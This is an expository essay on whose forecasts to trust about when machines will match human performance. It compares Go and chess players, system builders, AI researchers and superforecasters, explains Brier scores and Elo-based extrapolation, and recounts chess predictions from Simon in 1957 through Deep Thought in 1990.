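# Whom to ask when machines will match people: practitioners, AI researchers or forecasting specialists

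## Who can be asked when a machine will match people

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company Google DeepMind, won a five-game Go match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Before the match, professional players gave it a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose program had solved draughts, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he would bet on the human. Users of Metaculus, a website that collects probability estimates from the public, thought AlphaGo was moderately likely to win, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021).

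The same question arises for any skilled activity that a machine might take over. Nobody can look up the answer, so a student choosing a profession or a ministry planning for the next decade has to ask someone who ought to know. The people they could ask fall roughly into four groups, each with different evidence.

### The four groups and what they see

A domain practitioner is someone who does the activity at a professional level, such as a Go professional, a radiologist or a mathematician. Practitioners know from daily work how far a competent performance is from an excellent one, and which parts of the job outsiders overlook. They can also tell whether a machine's work is good enough, and researchers employ them to judge this. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of AI on job tasks, started from 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, an American database of occupations, and kept the 11,768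 on which it estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the working time. It collected evaluations only from people with relevant on-the-job experience, which excluded 13.7 percent of those who tried to take part.

Unlike judgements of this kind, a forecast concerns a machine that does not exist yet, and practitioners may have few opportunities to see how quickly the machines are changing. Hajin Lee, then secretary general of the International Go Federation, told Scientific American that when she heard of the challenge to Lee Sedol, she assumed the challengers had no idea how strong a top player was. After learning more about AlphaGo, she decided that she was the one who had misjudged her opponent.

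System builders are the engineers and researchers who work on the particular machine, or kind of machine, that the forecast is about. They see test results that nobody else has. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul, the public could study only the games it had played in October 2015 against Fan Hui, the European champion. Two outside researchers noted in CNRS News that only DeepMind's engineers could test the version Lee would face. But Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who contributed to AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that although internal tests had given the team confidence, it had not measured the current program against a human of Lee's strength.

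The heads of AI companies see much of what the builders see, including results from systems not yet on the market, but they also have money to raise. In its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours notes that they have the best view of the next generation of systems and an incentive to talk it up.

An AI researcher, in the broad sense, is anyone who publishes on or works in artificial intelligence, whether or not they work on the system in question. They know the methods and their history but depend largely on what others publish, and publication takes time. DeepMind, for example, beat Fan Hui in October but didn't announce it until the end of January. The field is also wide, and 80,000 Hours observes that a researcher can build a career on one type of algorithm without any practice in judging trends across the whole of AI. Who counts as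 a system builder and who as an AI researcher depends on the question. Schaeffer, who built a draughts system, was an AI researcher looking in from outside when the question was about AlphaGo.

Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts on scored questions, mostly about politics and economics, were unusually accurate. They have methods for handling evidence, such as looking for comparable cases and adjusting a probability when news arrives. They may know little about the machine or the activity, and because their records rest on near-term events, it is uncertain how far their skill extends to distant and unfamiliar ones. They are easily confused with the general membership of forecasting websites. For example, 571 people entered forecasts on Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), but the site is open to the public, so its crowd figure is not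 a superforecasters' figure.

Some people belong to two groups. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted shortly before the match that David Silver and Aja Huang, who helped to build AlphaGo, had substantial expertise in both Go and computer Go (*AlphaGo and AI Progress*). DeepMind also recruited Fan Hui after defeating him, which turned a practitioner into something close to a builder. Samotsvety, a team of highly successful superforecasters, has engaged with AI far more deeply than most superforecasters, and one of its leaders, Eli Lifland, went on to help forecast when AI would surpass human programmers. Such overlap gives a forecaster more knowledge to draw on, but it also makes it harder to say which group's success or failure the forecast should count as.

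Members of the same group may also arrive at their answers in different ways. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, divide forecasting techniques broadly into judgmental and statistical ones. The most common statistical technique is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster measures a rate of improvement and uses it to estimate when a given level will be reached. A Go professional with a table of past ratings can do this, while an engineer can rely on intuition. When one group forecasts better than another, the difference may therefore be due mostly to method rather than occupation.

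### Two senses of "reference class"

In forecasting, a reference class is a set of similar past events. To estimate how long a railway will take to build, a planner looks at how long earlier railways took, and the hard part is deciding which railways are similar enough. Schaeffer reasoned this way about Go. By his account, computers began to beat chess grandmasters regularly in 1989 but took another eight years to beat the world champion, and he had learned from both chess and draughts that experience counts for a lot. Someone who used the recent progress of Go programs as the comparison could have reached a different answer from the same facts.

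Here, "reference class" means the group of people whose forecasts someone takes as the expert view. Writers often don't say which group they have chosen. In *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, a 2016 Associated Press report, Youkyung Lee wrote that "experts" had expected a computer to take a decade to beat a professional, and a few paragraphs later that the Go community had expected computers to need a few generations to match human players. The two forecasts have slightly different targets, but they differ more in who made them. Brundage objected to claims about what experts had expected because he knew of no rigorous effort to collect expert opinion on computer Go. Without such an effort, the expert view in a news report could depend on whom the reporter called.

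Researchers who run formal studies also have to choose whom to ask, but they record their choice. For their research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. They call choosing the experts critically important to any such study. They invited 32 people, mainly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and 15 accepted. This was a sensible panel for deciding what forecasting researchers should work on, but a panel of radiologists or professional translators would have been a different reference class.

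### How to judge a forecast

The simplest forecast is a single date. It doesn't show how sure the forecaster was, so after the event one can only count the years by which it missed. In early 2021, the Metaculus forecast for the first "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system with broad rather than specialised ability, was 2036. Astral Codex Ten also reported that the middle half of the probability lay between 2029 and 2059, with about 10 percent on the next few years and another 10 percent on a wait of more than a century. A single date is a poor summary of such a wide range, so timeline forecasts, which predict when a machine will reach a stated level, often give two or three dates, each with the probability that the machine will have reached that level by then.

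A group's answers also need a summary, usually the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order. The median hides disagreement. In the large survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours discusses, some respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task within a few years and others only after hundreds of years. Individual forecasts can also lie far from the group's figure, so selective quotation can make forecasters look either right or wrong about the AlphaGo match. On Good Judgment Open, one superforecaster put AlphaGo's chances at 8 percent and another participant gave odds of 65 to 75 percent that Lee would win all five games, while the crowd as a whole made the program a moderate favourite.

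The date of a forecast also matters. The final crowd figure on the Good Judgment Open question was 98 percent for AlphaGo, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won the first two games.

A forecast stated as a probability is harder to check than one stated as a date. If someone gives an event a 20 percent chance and it happens, that doesn't refute the forecast, since such events should happen one time in five. But one can check a forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that there are none yet for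 AGI. The available evidence therefore has to come from narrower achievements that machines have already reached or failed to reach by a stated date.

Calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days, and gives 30 percent every morning, is well calibrated and of little use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For N yes-or-no questions it is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

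Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. Suppose one person gave 70 percent to an event that then happened, and another gave it 20 percent. Their scores are (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.49 and 0.04. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a convenient baseline for an uninformative forecaster.

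Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Both exaggeration and excessive caution worsen the expected score.

Published scores are not always directly comparable, for two reasons. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. Some questions are also harder than others, so a score of 0.15 on one set may reflect more skill than 0.10 on another. Good Judgment Open therefore also lists a relative score, which compares each person with the others who answered the same question. Even a relative score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. The 70 percent forecaster in the example did better than the 20 percent forecaster on that occasion, but it would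 take a longer record to show which of them is the better guide.

### What counts as matching people

Asking anyone when machines will match people is useful only if everyone agrees on what event they are predicting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a forecasting target usually has to be well specified and unambiguously checkable to have any value. "Matching humans" alone doesn't meet these requirements, because it can refer to several events that may be decades apart.

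In a game, beating one professional is much easier than beating the champion. By Schaeffer's reckoning, machines took eight years to get from one to the other in chess. In Go they took five months, although CNRS News estimated that Fan Hui, the professional AlphaGo beat first, ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world. The wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as the choice of opponent. Metaculus' *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015, after AlphaGo had beaten a professional but before DeepMind announced it. After the announcement, forecasters still had to consider whether that match was official enough to count.

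The chance of winning a game also differs from the chance of winning a match. If AlphaGo had a 10 percent chance in each game, and the games were independent, its chance of winning at least three of the five would have been under 1 percent. But the games were not independent, because a program that turned out to be stronger than expected in the first game would be stronger than expected in all of them. The professionals' figure for a single game therefore cannot be converted directly into odds on the match, or compared directly with a forecasting site's odds on the match.

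Outside games, forecasters often use a test as a substitute for the ability they care about. The 2021 Metaculus question required a single system to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), score at least 600 on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, do well on a set of language puzzles and play a particular video game. Astral Codex Ten considered this easier than full human-level intelligence. Another Metaculus definition adds robotic skills, and 80,000 Hours criticises it for two reasons. The robotics requirement could delay the date well past the point at which AI does most desk work, and a system might meet every condition but be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific insight.

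Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap seems puzzling, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Part of the reason may be that full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, which may happen some time after the machines can do the work. Respondents may also not have thought the two questions through together. In such surveys, different framings of the same definition can move the estimates by ten to 15 years.

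## The argument against asking professional players

According to a common argument, professional players are the wrong people to ask when a machine will match them. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The date depends on how far the machine is behind the best players, how fast it is catching up, and how much effort and computing power people will put into it from now on.
2. Professional players know, at most, how far behind it is.
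3. The people who build the machine know how fast it is improving and what effort and computing power are to come.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants to know the date should ask the builders and not the players.

The conclusion also assumes that the builders can find out how far behind the machine is. This is usually easy in a game, because they can look up ratings or pay a strong player for a few games. A professional has no comparable way to learn a company's plans. The argument is therefore mainly about access to information, and it wouldn't apply to a professional who joined the company, as Fan Hui did.

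### How the gap and the rate determine the date

Elo ratings, a common measure of strength in chess and computer Go, make it possible to try the argument out with numbers. If one side's rating is D points below the other's, its expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has a 1/11, or about 9 percent, chance of winning a game. The 5 to 10 percent chance per game that professionals gave AlphaGo against Lee Sedol would correspond to a gap of roughly 380 to 510 points.

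Suppose that a program is 400 points below the champion and gains 40 points on him each year. If this continues, it will draw level in 400/40 = 10 years. Other gaps and rates give these waiting times:

| Gap today | Closing at 20 points a year | Closing at 40 points a year | Closing at 80 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 points | 15 years | 7.5 years | 3.75 years |
| 400 points | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
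| 500 points | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years |

At 40 points a year, every 40 points of error in the gap, in either direction, moves the forecast date by one year. Overestimating the rate causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same factor. If the program gains only 20 points a year, the forecast is ten years too early, but if it gains 80, the forecast is five years too late.

However, a small error in the gap, say 10 percent, matters about as much as a 10 percent error in the rate. The rate deserves more attention only if people are more likely to get it badly wrong, and they probably are. Someone who thought the gap was 800 rating points instead of 400 would expect the program to score about one point in a hundred games, and would notice the mistake when it scored nine. Measuring the rate, by contrast, requires comparable results from several years, and the rate may change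 right afterwards.

Such a change can make a forecast wrong even if the forecaster was right about everything that could be measured. Suppose the program gains 40 points a year for two years, which leaves a gap of 320, and then a large company takes it over and triples the rate to 120. The program closes the gap in another two years and eight months, so it draws level less than five years after the forecast instead of ten. More computing power can also produce a sudden jump. Brundage pointed out that hardware alone separated amateur-level versions of AlphaGo from professional-level ones.

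The calculation also assumes that each further point is as easy to gain as the last, which may not be true. When Brundage extrapolated from the relationship between AlphaGo's hardware and its rating to predict its strength against Lee, he warned that additional hardware might help less at higher levels of play.

### What players and builders actually know

Players can misjudge even the gap between themselves and the machine. They can tell when a move is weak by human standards, but a machine's strange move may be strong for reasons that no human has worked out. They may also be wrong about how much better than them it is possible to play. A champion who believes that the best humans play almost perfectly will expect the machine's last few hundred rating points to be the hardest to gain, since they would require near-perfect play. If perfect play is far above the champion's level, the machine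 may pass him without slowing down. Brundage suspected that human skill covers a fairly narrow range of the possible levels. He noted that programs for Atari video games were roughly level with people only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, before most of them moved well ahead.

However, players can know more than the size of the gap between machines and people. When programs play in public tournaments or on rated servers, a player can follow their progress as easily as an engineer can. Neither players nor outside engineers can see unpublished results. Rémi Coulom, who designed the rival program Crazy Stone, had no access to DeepMind's tests. Outside engineers also disagreed widely in their forecasts. Coulom had thought a computer victory was a decade or more away, while Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, gave it five years at most.

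Even fewer people know how much effort will go into a problem in the future. According to Brundage, about a year before AlphaGo's first victory, a gathering of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go, but they did not know whether anyone would make that effort. Even an engineer on such a project may not know next year's computing budget, because executives set it.

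AI researchers also disagree about how much each input to AI progress matters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs. On average, they thought a slower fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and less research effort or less progress in algorithms the least. But the answers varied widely, and so many were exactly 0 or 100 percent that the survey team suspected some respondents had misunderstood the question.

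People can also be too close to a project to judge it well. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites research in which managers were often good at estimating how long a project would take, as long as they weren't directly involved in it. Its most striking example of builders going wrong is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed one of IBM's first computers. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider this the most reliable-looking estimate available at the time, but it was far too optimistic. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert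 Dreyfus, who had no background in the field, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. These cases show that a strong team with a detailed plan can be badly mistaken, but not that outsiders usually do better, since the predictions are famous partly because of how they turned out.

### When experience leads to good judgement

People can also have the right information and judge it badly. Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that some researchers had found experts impressive and others had found them poor because they had studied different kinds of work. Those who studied physicists and chess masters found skill, while those who studied clinical psychologists and stockbrokers mostly did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors did some parts of their work well and others badly, so he listed them among both the good and the poor performers.

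The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions very quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick and clear feedback. A nurse who cares for newborn babies can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and she soon learns whether she was right. Someone who picks shares lacks reliable cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to skill, since people without the skill can be just as confident.

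A professional player meets both conditions when choosing a move. Predicting when a machine will become champion is a different task, which a player may face only once in a career. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks but not others. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein warn that neither professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill stops.

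System builders quickly find out whether a change has made their program stronger, so their expectations for the next few months deserve some trust. They and other AI researchers get much less feedback on forecasts for the next ten years. When Armstrong and colleagues compared the task of predicting AI timelines with Shanteau's list of the features that help experts perform well, the only clear match was that people expect and tolerate some errors. The task is not repetitive, feedback is scarce, and objective analysis is difficult.

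Armstrong and colleagues also reported that experts' dates for human-level AI were no different from those of non-experts, which would be a strong reason not to ask AI researchers. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong recounted the predictions, 8 percent of those from researchers working on general AI were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23 percent of those from other AI researchers. The data are sparse and show only that the groups differed, not which was right.

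Superforecasters are the only group that practises forecasting and is scored on it. However, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on automated forecasting, cautions that forecasting skill in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to another.

None of the groups has had much practice at predicting distant AI milestones, but progress may be regular enough to forecast. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) considered why AI experts should have any foresight, given that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They answered that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, and that AI performance in games and computer vision has shown similar trends. Experts could use these trends in their forecasts, as could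 anyone else who had the measurements.

### What each group stands to gain

A forecaster with good information and good judgement may still have reasons to skew the answer. Builders have money and reputation at stake, which usually gives them reason to predict an early date. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to found an AI company or work for one, which adds to the bias towards early dates. 80,000 Hours regards company leaders as a group plainly selected for optimism about AI. Just before a public match, though, a builder may prefer to sound modest, because losing after boasting is embarrassing.

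Players have pride and a livelihood to protect. Kahneman and Klein remark that few people enjoy being replaced by machines or algorithms. They were writing about resistance to new tools at work, but the same feeling could lead players to predict a late date, and a player who is about to face the machine has another reason to sound confident. AI researchers who depend on grants benefit when their field looks promising, although those whose methods compete with the new system may be reluctant to admit that it works.

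Superforecasters have the simplest incentive, because their reputation depends on being accurate. That incentive is weaker when nobody will be able to score their forecasts for decades.

Knowing what people stand to gain can help a listener guess which way they are likely to err, but not by how much. An investor who automatically doubled every timeline a company founder gave would do badly if the founder was right.

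### Trends, models and track records

Brundage thinks that measuring the trend matters more than choosing between players and engineers. His *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) drew on earlier studies of technology forecasting, which found that quantitative forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. Many technologies had also improved along a simple exponential curve. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, he argued that nobody should have taken gut feelings about computer Go very seriously, even those of experts, and that the few actual extrapolations had not been far off.

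Research on other kinds of prediction supports him. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the humans in eight, with no difference in the other 65. A rule has the advantage of treating the same evidence the same way every time, which people often fail to do. But these studies were about matters such as which patients would fall ill or which students would do well, not when someone would invent something. For the claim that models beat intuition in AI, Brundage cites only Armstrong and colleagues, whose evidence includes case studies of just five predictions.

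Kahneman and Klein also list what a rule needs to work, including a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and little risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. Go ratings provide a measurable outcome, but a large company's entry into the field is a change that could make an old trend useless. Brundage recognised this problem and wanted regular forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. He also did not rely entirely on trends. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance against Lee Sedol partly because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, seemed confident and had seen the private results.

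In their 2024 paper, Grace and colleagues call AI researchers "among the best-positioned to make informative educated guesses", because they know the technology and have watched it develop. They don't claim that researchers are skilled forecasters, and they treat changes in answers when a question is reworded as evidence of inaccuracy. They hope that averaging many noisy answers will cancel some of the errors, as it has in other fields. This works only to the extent that the errors differ. If most researchers overlook the same development, the average won't account for it.

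Another approach is to ask for a causal model of the technology, which explains what drives progress, whereas a trend shows only that progress has occurred. Armstrong and colleagues think the best predictions probably come from models that break the problem into parts. They distinguish goals that people can reach with more work and resources, which they call grind, from goals that require a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable, but nobody can estimate when mathematicians will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, by measuring the distance left and dividing by their annual progress. The gap-and-rate calculation therefore suits a game in which programs improve steadily, but may be meaningless where an essential idea is missing.

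A forecast from a detailed causal model can still depend on a guess. If someone argues that AI will match people once computers reach a certain speed, and uses the trend in hardware to find the date, that date depends on the person's judgement about which speed is enough. This is a reason to doubt the view of some who would go further and prefer one person with such a model to any number of good forecasters without one.

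Those who prefer proven forecasters would choose whom to ask by looking at records. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy figures for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The most accurate would then receive more weight on longer-range questions. Sarma and colleagues also mention an early comparison in which superforecasters underestimated progress the most, so a good general record may not be enough. The proposal's great advantage is that it would use evidence, rather than argument, to decide whose forecasts to trust. Its weakness is that accuracy over two years may not carry over to 20, particularly if short-range questions can be answered by extending a trend and long-range ones require predicting when it will break.

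### What practitioners know about the work

The best defence of practitioners is that they know what the work consists of. Kahneman and Klein describe intensive care nurses who could recognise serious infections in newborns before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. An engineer who built a machine from the textbooks and tested it on textbook cases could have wrongly thought it matched the nurses.

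For the earlier calculation, practitioners can say what a machine must do to match people. This helps little in chess or Go, where a machine that wins enough games has matched the champion whatever anyone thinks of its style. It helps much more with a job that has many parts, some of which no test covers. Brundage gives the example of a customer service worker whose job requires both language and perception. Even if one system is good at language and another at perception, people may not be able to combine them into a system that does the job. Someone who does that work every day is well placed to notice which combinations of skills it needs.

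This defence has two limits. First, practitioners, like the nurses, can't always describe the skills that make their knowledge valuable, so a short questionnaire is unlikely to capture what they know. Second, a machine may be able to learn from examples a skill that people can't put into words. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, so nobody had to explain what made each move good.

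## Chess: forecasts from 1958 to 1997

Chess can be used to test the argument against asking players, because players, programmers and AI researchers all predicted when a machine would beat the world champion, and the date is now known. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York, as Friedel (2026) recounts in *Kasparov on machine intelligence*. If the argument is right, the programmers' predictions should have been closest to that date, and the players' should have been further off.

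### A ten-year forecast and a ten-year bet

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, gave a banquet talk to American operations researchers. He had written it with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces the talk's four predictions for the next ten years. The first was that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon and Newell were both AI researchers and system builders, since they had written a chess program with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation.

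Hans Berliner, a strong player who later became world correspondence champion and a computer scientist, had read about the program and laughed at the prediction. In a memoir included in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, he wrote that he knew too much about chess to believe it. The program had never played a tournament game, and he saw nothing in it that resembled master-level play. He was right in this case, as the builders' prediction was 30 years too early. Simon later said he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. He also told Berliner that such predictions were important because they motivated a field to pursue its goals. A date chosen to motivate a field is partly a target, so anyone who plans around it as a forecast is likely to be disappointed.

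Players were divided in the 1960s. In *Chess and Computers*, Winter quotes a 1963 report of a discussion on Moscow television about whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. Yuri Averbakh, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), thought that in about 35 years machines could compete with masters and even grandmasters. They did so about ten years sooner than he predicted. The former world champion Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could not outplay people, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. David Bronstein correctly expected separate championships for people and machines. Also in 1963, the chess writers Horowitz and Rothenberg expected humans to keep the title for centuries, unless someone produced a "fantastic superspeed electronic brain". Bobby Fischer, who would become champion in 1972, wrote in 1968, without giving a date, that a computer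 could eventually win the title, since this couldn't be as hard as putting a man on the moon.

The best-known forecast by a player began at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968. David Levy, the Scottish champion, beat John McCarthy, a professor of AI at Stanford, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that within ten years a program would be able to beat Levy. Levy offered to bet him £500 that none would, and their host Donald Michie, who ran an AI department at Edinburgh, took half of McCarthy's side (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). The £500 was more than half of Levy's annual salary, he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). The AI researcher Seymour Papert later joined the bet against Levy. He would have bet on five years, but Levy thought that unfair to Papert and insisted on ten. Ed Kozdrowicki, who co-wrote a chess program, also bet against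 Levy. In about 1974 Michie doubled his own stake, which brought the total to £1,250.

Levy's reasoning in 1968 was based on the gap between programs and human players. He had recently beaten a program with little trouble, and he thought McCarthy didn't realise how much there was in chess. Over the next decade he became an International Master, the title below grandmaster, and helped to run the computer tournaments where programmers exchanged ideas.

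In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, in Toronto. It was good at short tactical sequences but could not look far ahead, so Levy made moves that looked pointless and would matter only much later. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he experimented with sharp, tactical play and lost, then returned to his slow strategy and won the match 3½–1½. His 70 percent score corresponds to a rating gap of about 150 points under the Elo formula. Levy put the real gap at 200 or more because he had taken an unnecessary risk in the game he lost.

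Kozdrowicki never paid, but McCarthy did, and wrote that he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, but all the real progress had come from "brute force", examining enormous numbers of positions with little understanding of any of them.

Levy's ten-year forecast was right, but his longer-range view at the time was much too pessimistic. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* records that in about 1973 he speculated that no program would become an International Master before the end of the century and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979 he was sure that a computer would eventually be champion. That year he made a second bet, for five years, which he won by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984. He then stopped betting because he could see that programs were making serious progress. When he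 agreed to play Deep Thought at the end of 1989, he predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. His forecasts for his own games were accurate, perhaps because he knew his opponents well and seldom had to look more than a few years ahead.

### Programmers disagree

Around 1982, at a North American computer chess championship, several participants discussed when a program might become world champion. Monroe Newborn, a professor at McGill University and the programmer of Ostrich, thought it could happen within five years. Michael Valvo, an International Master who was directing the tournament, thought ten. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the home-computer program Sargon, said 15, and Ken Thompson, co-creator of the leading machine Belle, said more than 20. Others said it would never happen. The most common forecast was by 2000 or shortly afterwards.

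The programmers had access to similar information about the state of the field, so their disagreement needs another explanation. Thompson's long forecast probably came from a belief that brute force was reaching its limits. A message by mclure (1981), *John McCarthy and computer chess*, reports his view that the method might have hit a "brick wall". In a reply, another programmer, who signed himself jim (1981), estimated that his own program could never search more than about 13 plies deep, where a ply is one move by one side, and that reaching this depth would take 400,000 processors. But he also thought that a program searching that far ahead would find tactical ideas so deep that they looked like strategy. If he was right, a program might be able to beat skilled human players without understanding strategy.

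In 1984, a panel of experts at an Association for Computing Machinery conference still could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

Levy then tried to measure the trend in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986). Accounts of his answer differ. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion among chess enthusiasts on the internet, cites *How Computers Play Chess*, a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn, and reports that he extended a graph of programs' 1967–1985 performance ratings and reached the champion's level in 1994. But in *The Games Computers Play*, an early 2016 HuffPost article mainly about his mistaken forecast for Go, Levy recalled that he had predicted 1997. The earlier account is more trustworthy, because it cites Levy's own book and was written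 before anyone knew the answer. The 1994 forecast was still a good one for an extrapolation made in 1986, since it missed by only three years.

### Kasparov and the builders of Deep Thought

In January 1988 a questioner at a Paris press conference asked Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, at a tournament in California. Both accounts come from *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990), by the machine's builders, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues. Deep Thought won five other games there and tied for first place, so one lucky game does not explain Kasparov's error.

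In a 1989 interview with a French magazine, translated by Winter, Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and said, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" That October, after winning both games of an exhibition against Deep Thought, he predicted that machines would be able to beat strong grandmasters in two or three years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ \`Mates Computer*. Soon afterwards, on a visit to Harvard, he said that when computers became strong enough to worry him, he would take the time to find a way to deal with them. Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in the Early 1990s* (2015) reprints that report.

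The October forecast is hard to reconcile with "no way", but it doesn't contradict "never", because a machine can beat strong grandmasters and still lose to the champion. After Larsen's defeat, Kasparov seems to have changed his mind about other grandmasters more than about himself. In the Harvard remark he was less absolute than in the interview, and allowed that a machine might become a threat. In the interview he argued that a machine couldn't write a novel or conduct an interview, so it would lack the intuition and imagination to beat him. This general claim about intelligence was a poor basis for a forecast about chess, since Deep Blue eventually won without being able to do either.

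Kasparov had some evidence for his view. He beat Deep Thought easily in 1989, and in February 1996 he lost the first game to Deep Blue but won the match 4–2, as Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (1996) reports. His match results alone supported his view until May 1997, when he lost a rematch to Deep Blue.

Berliner, who had laughed at Simon's ten-year forecast, was now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and had built a rival machine, Hitech. In a February 1989 newspaper column, *'Deep Thought' in chess*, Rocks reported Berliner's prediction that a successor to Deep Thought would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. A month later, *Computer slayer* (Keene, 1989) gave the figure as four years. Hsu and colleagues built Deep Thought as graduate students, and they write that the faculty members who worked on computer chess had no connection with their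 team, so Rocks was wrong to believe that Berliner ran the project. Berliner was an experienced builder judging someone else's machine, and his forecast was four or five years too early. According to Compute! (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer champion within four years, which was also too early.

In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues, who had built Deep Thought, expected the next version to play its first game in 1992 and to examine about a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought. They thought the extra speed alone might well make it stronger than any human player in history.

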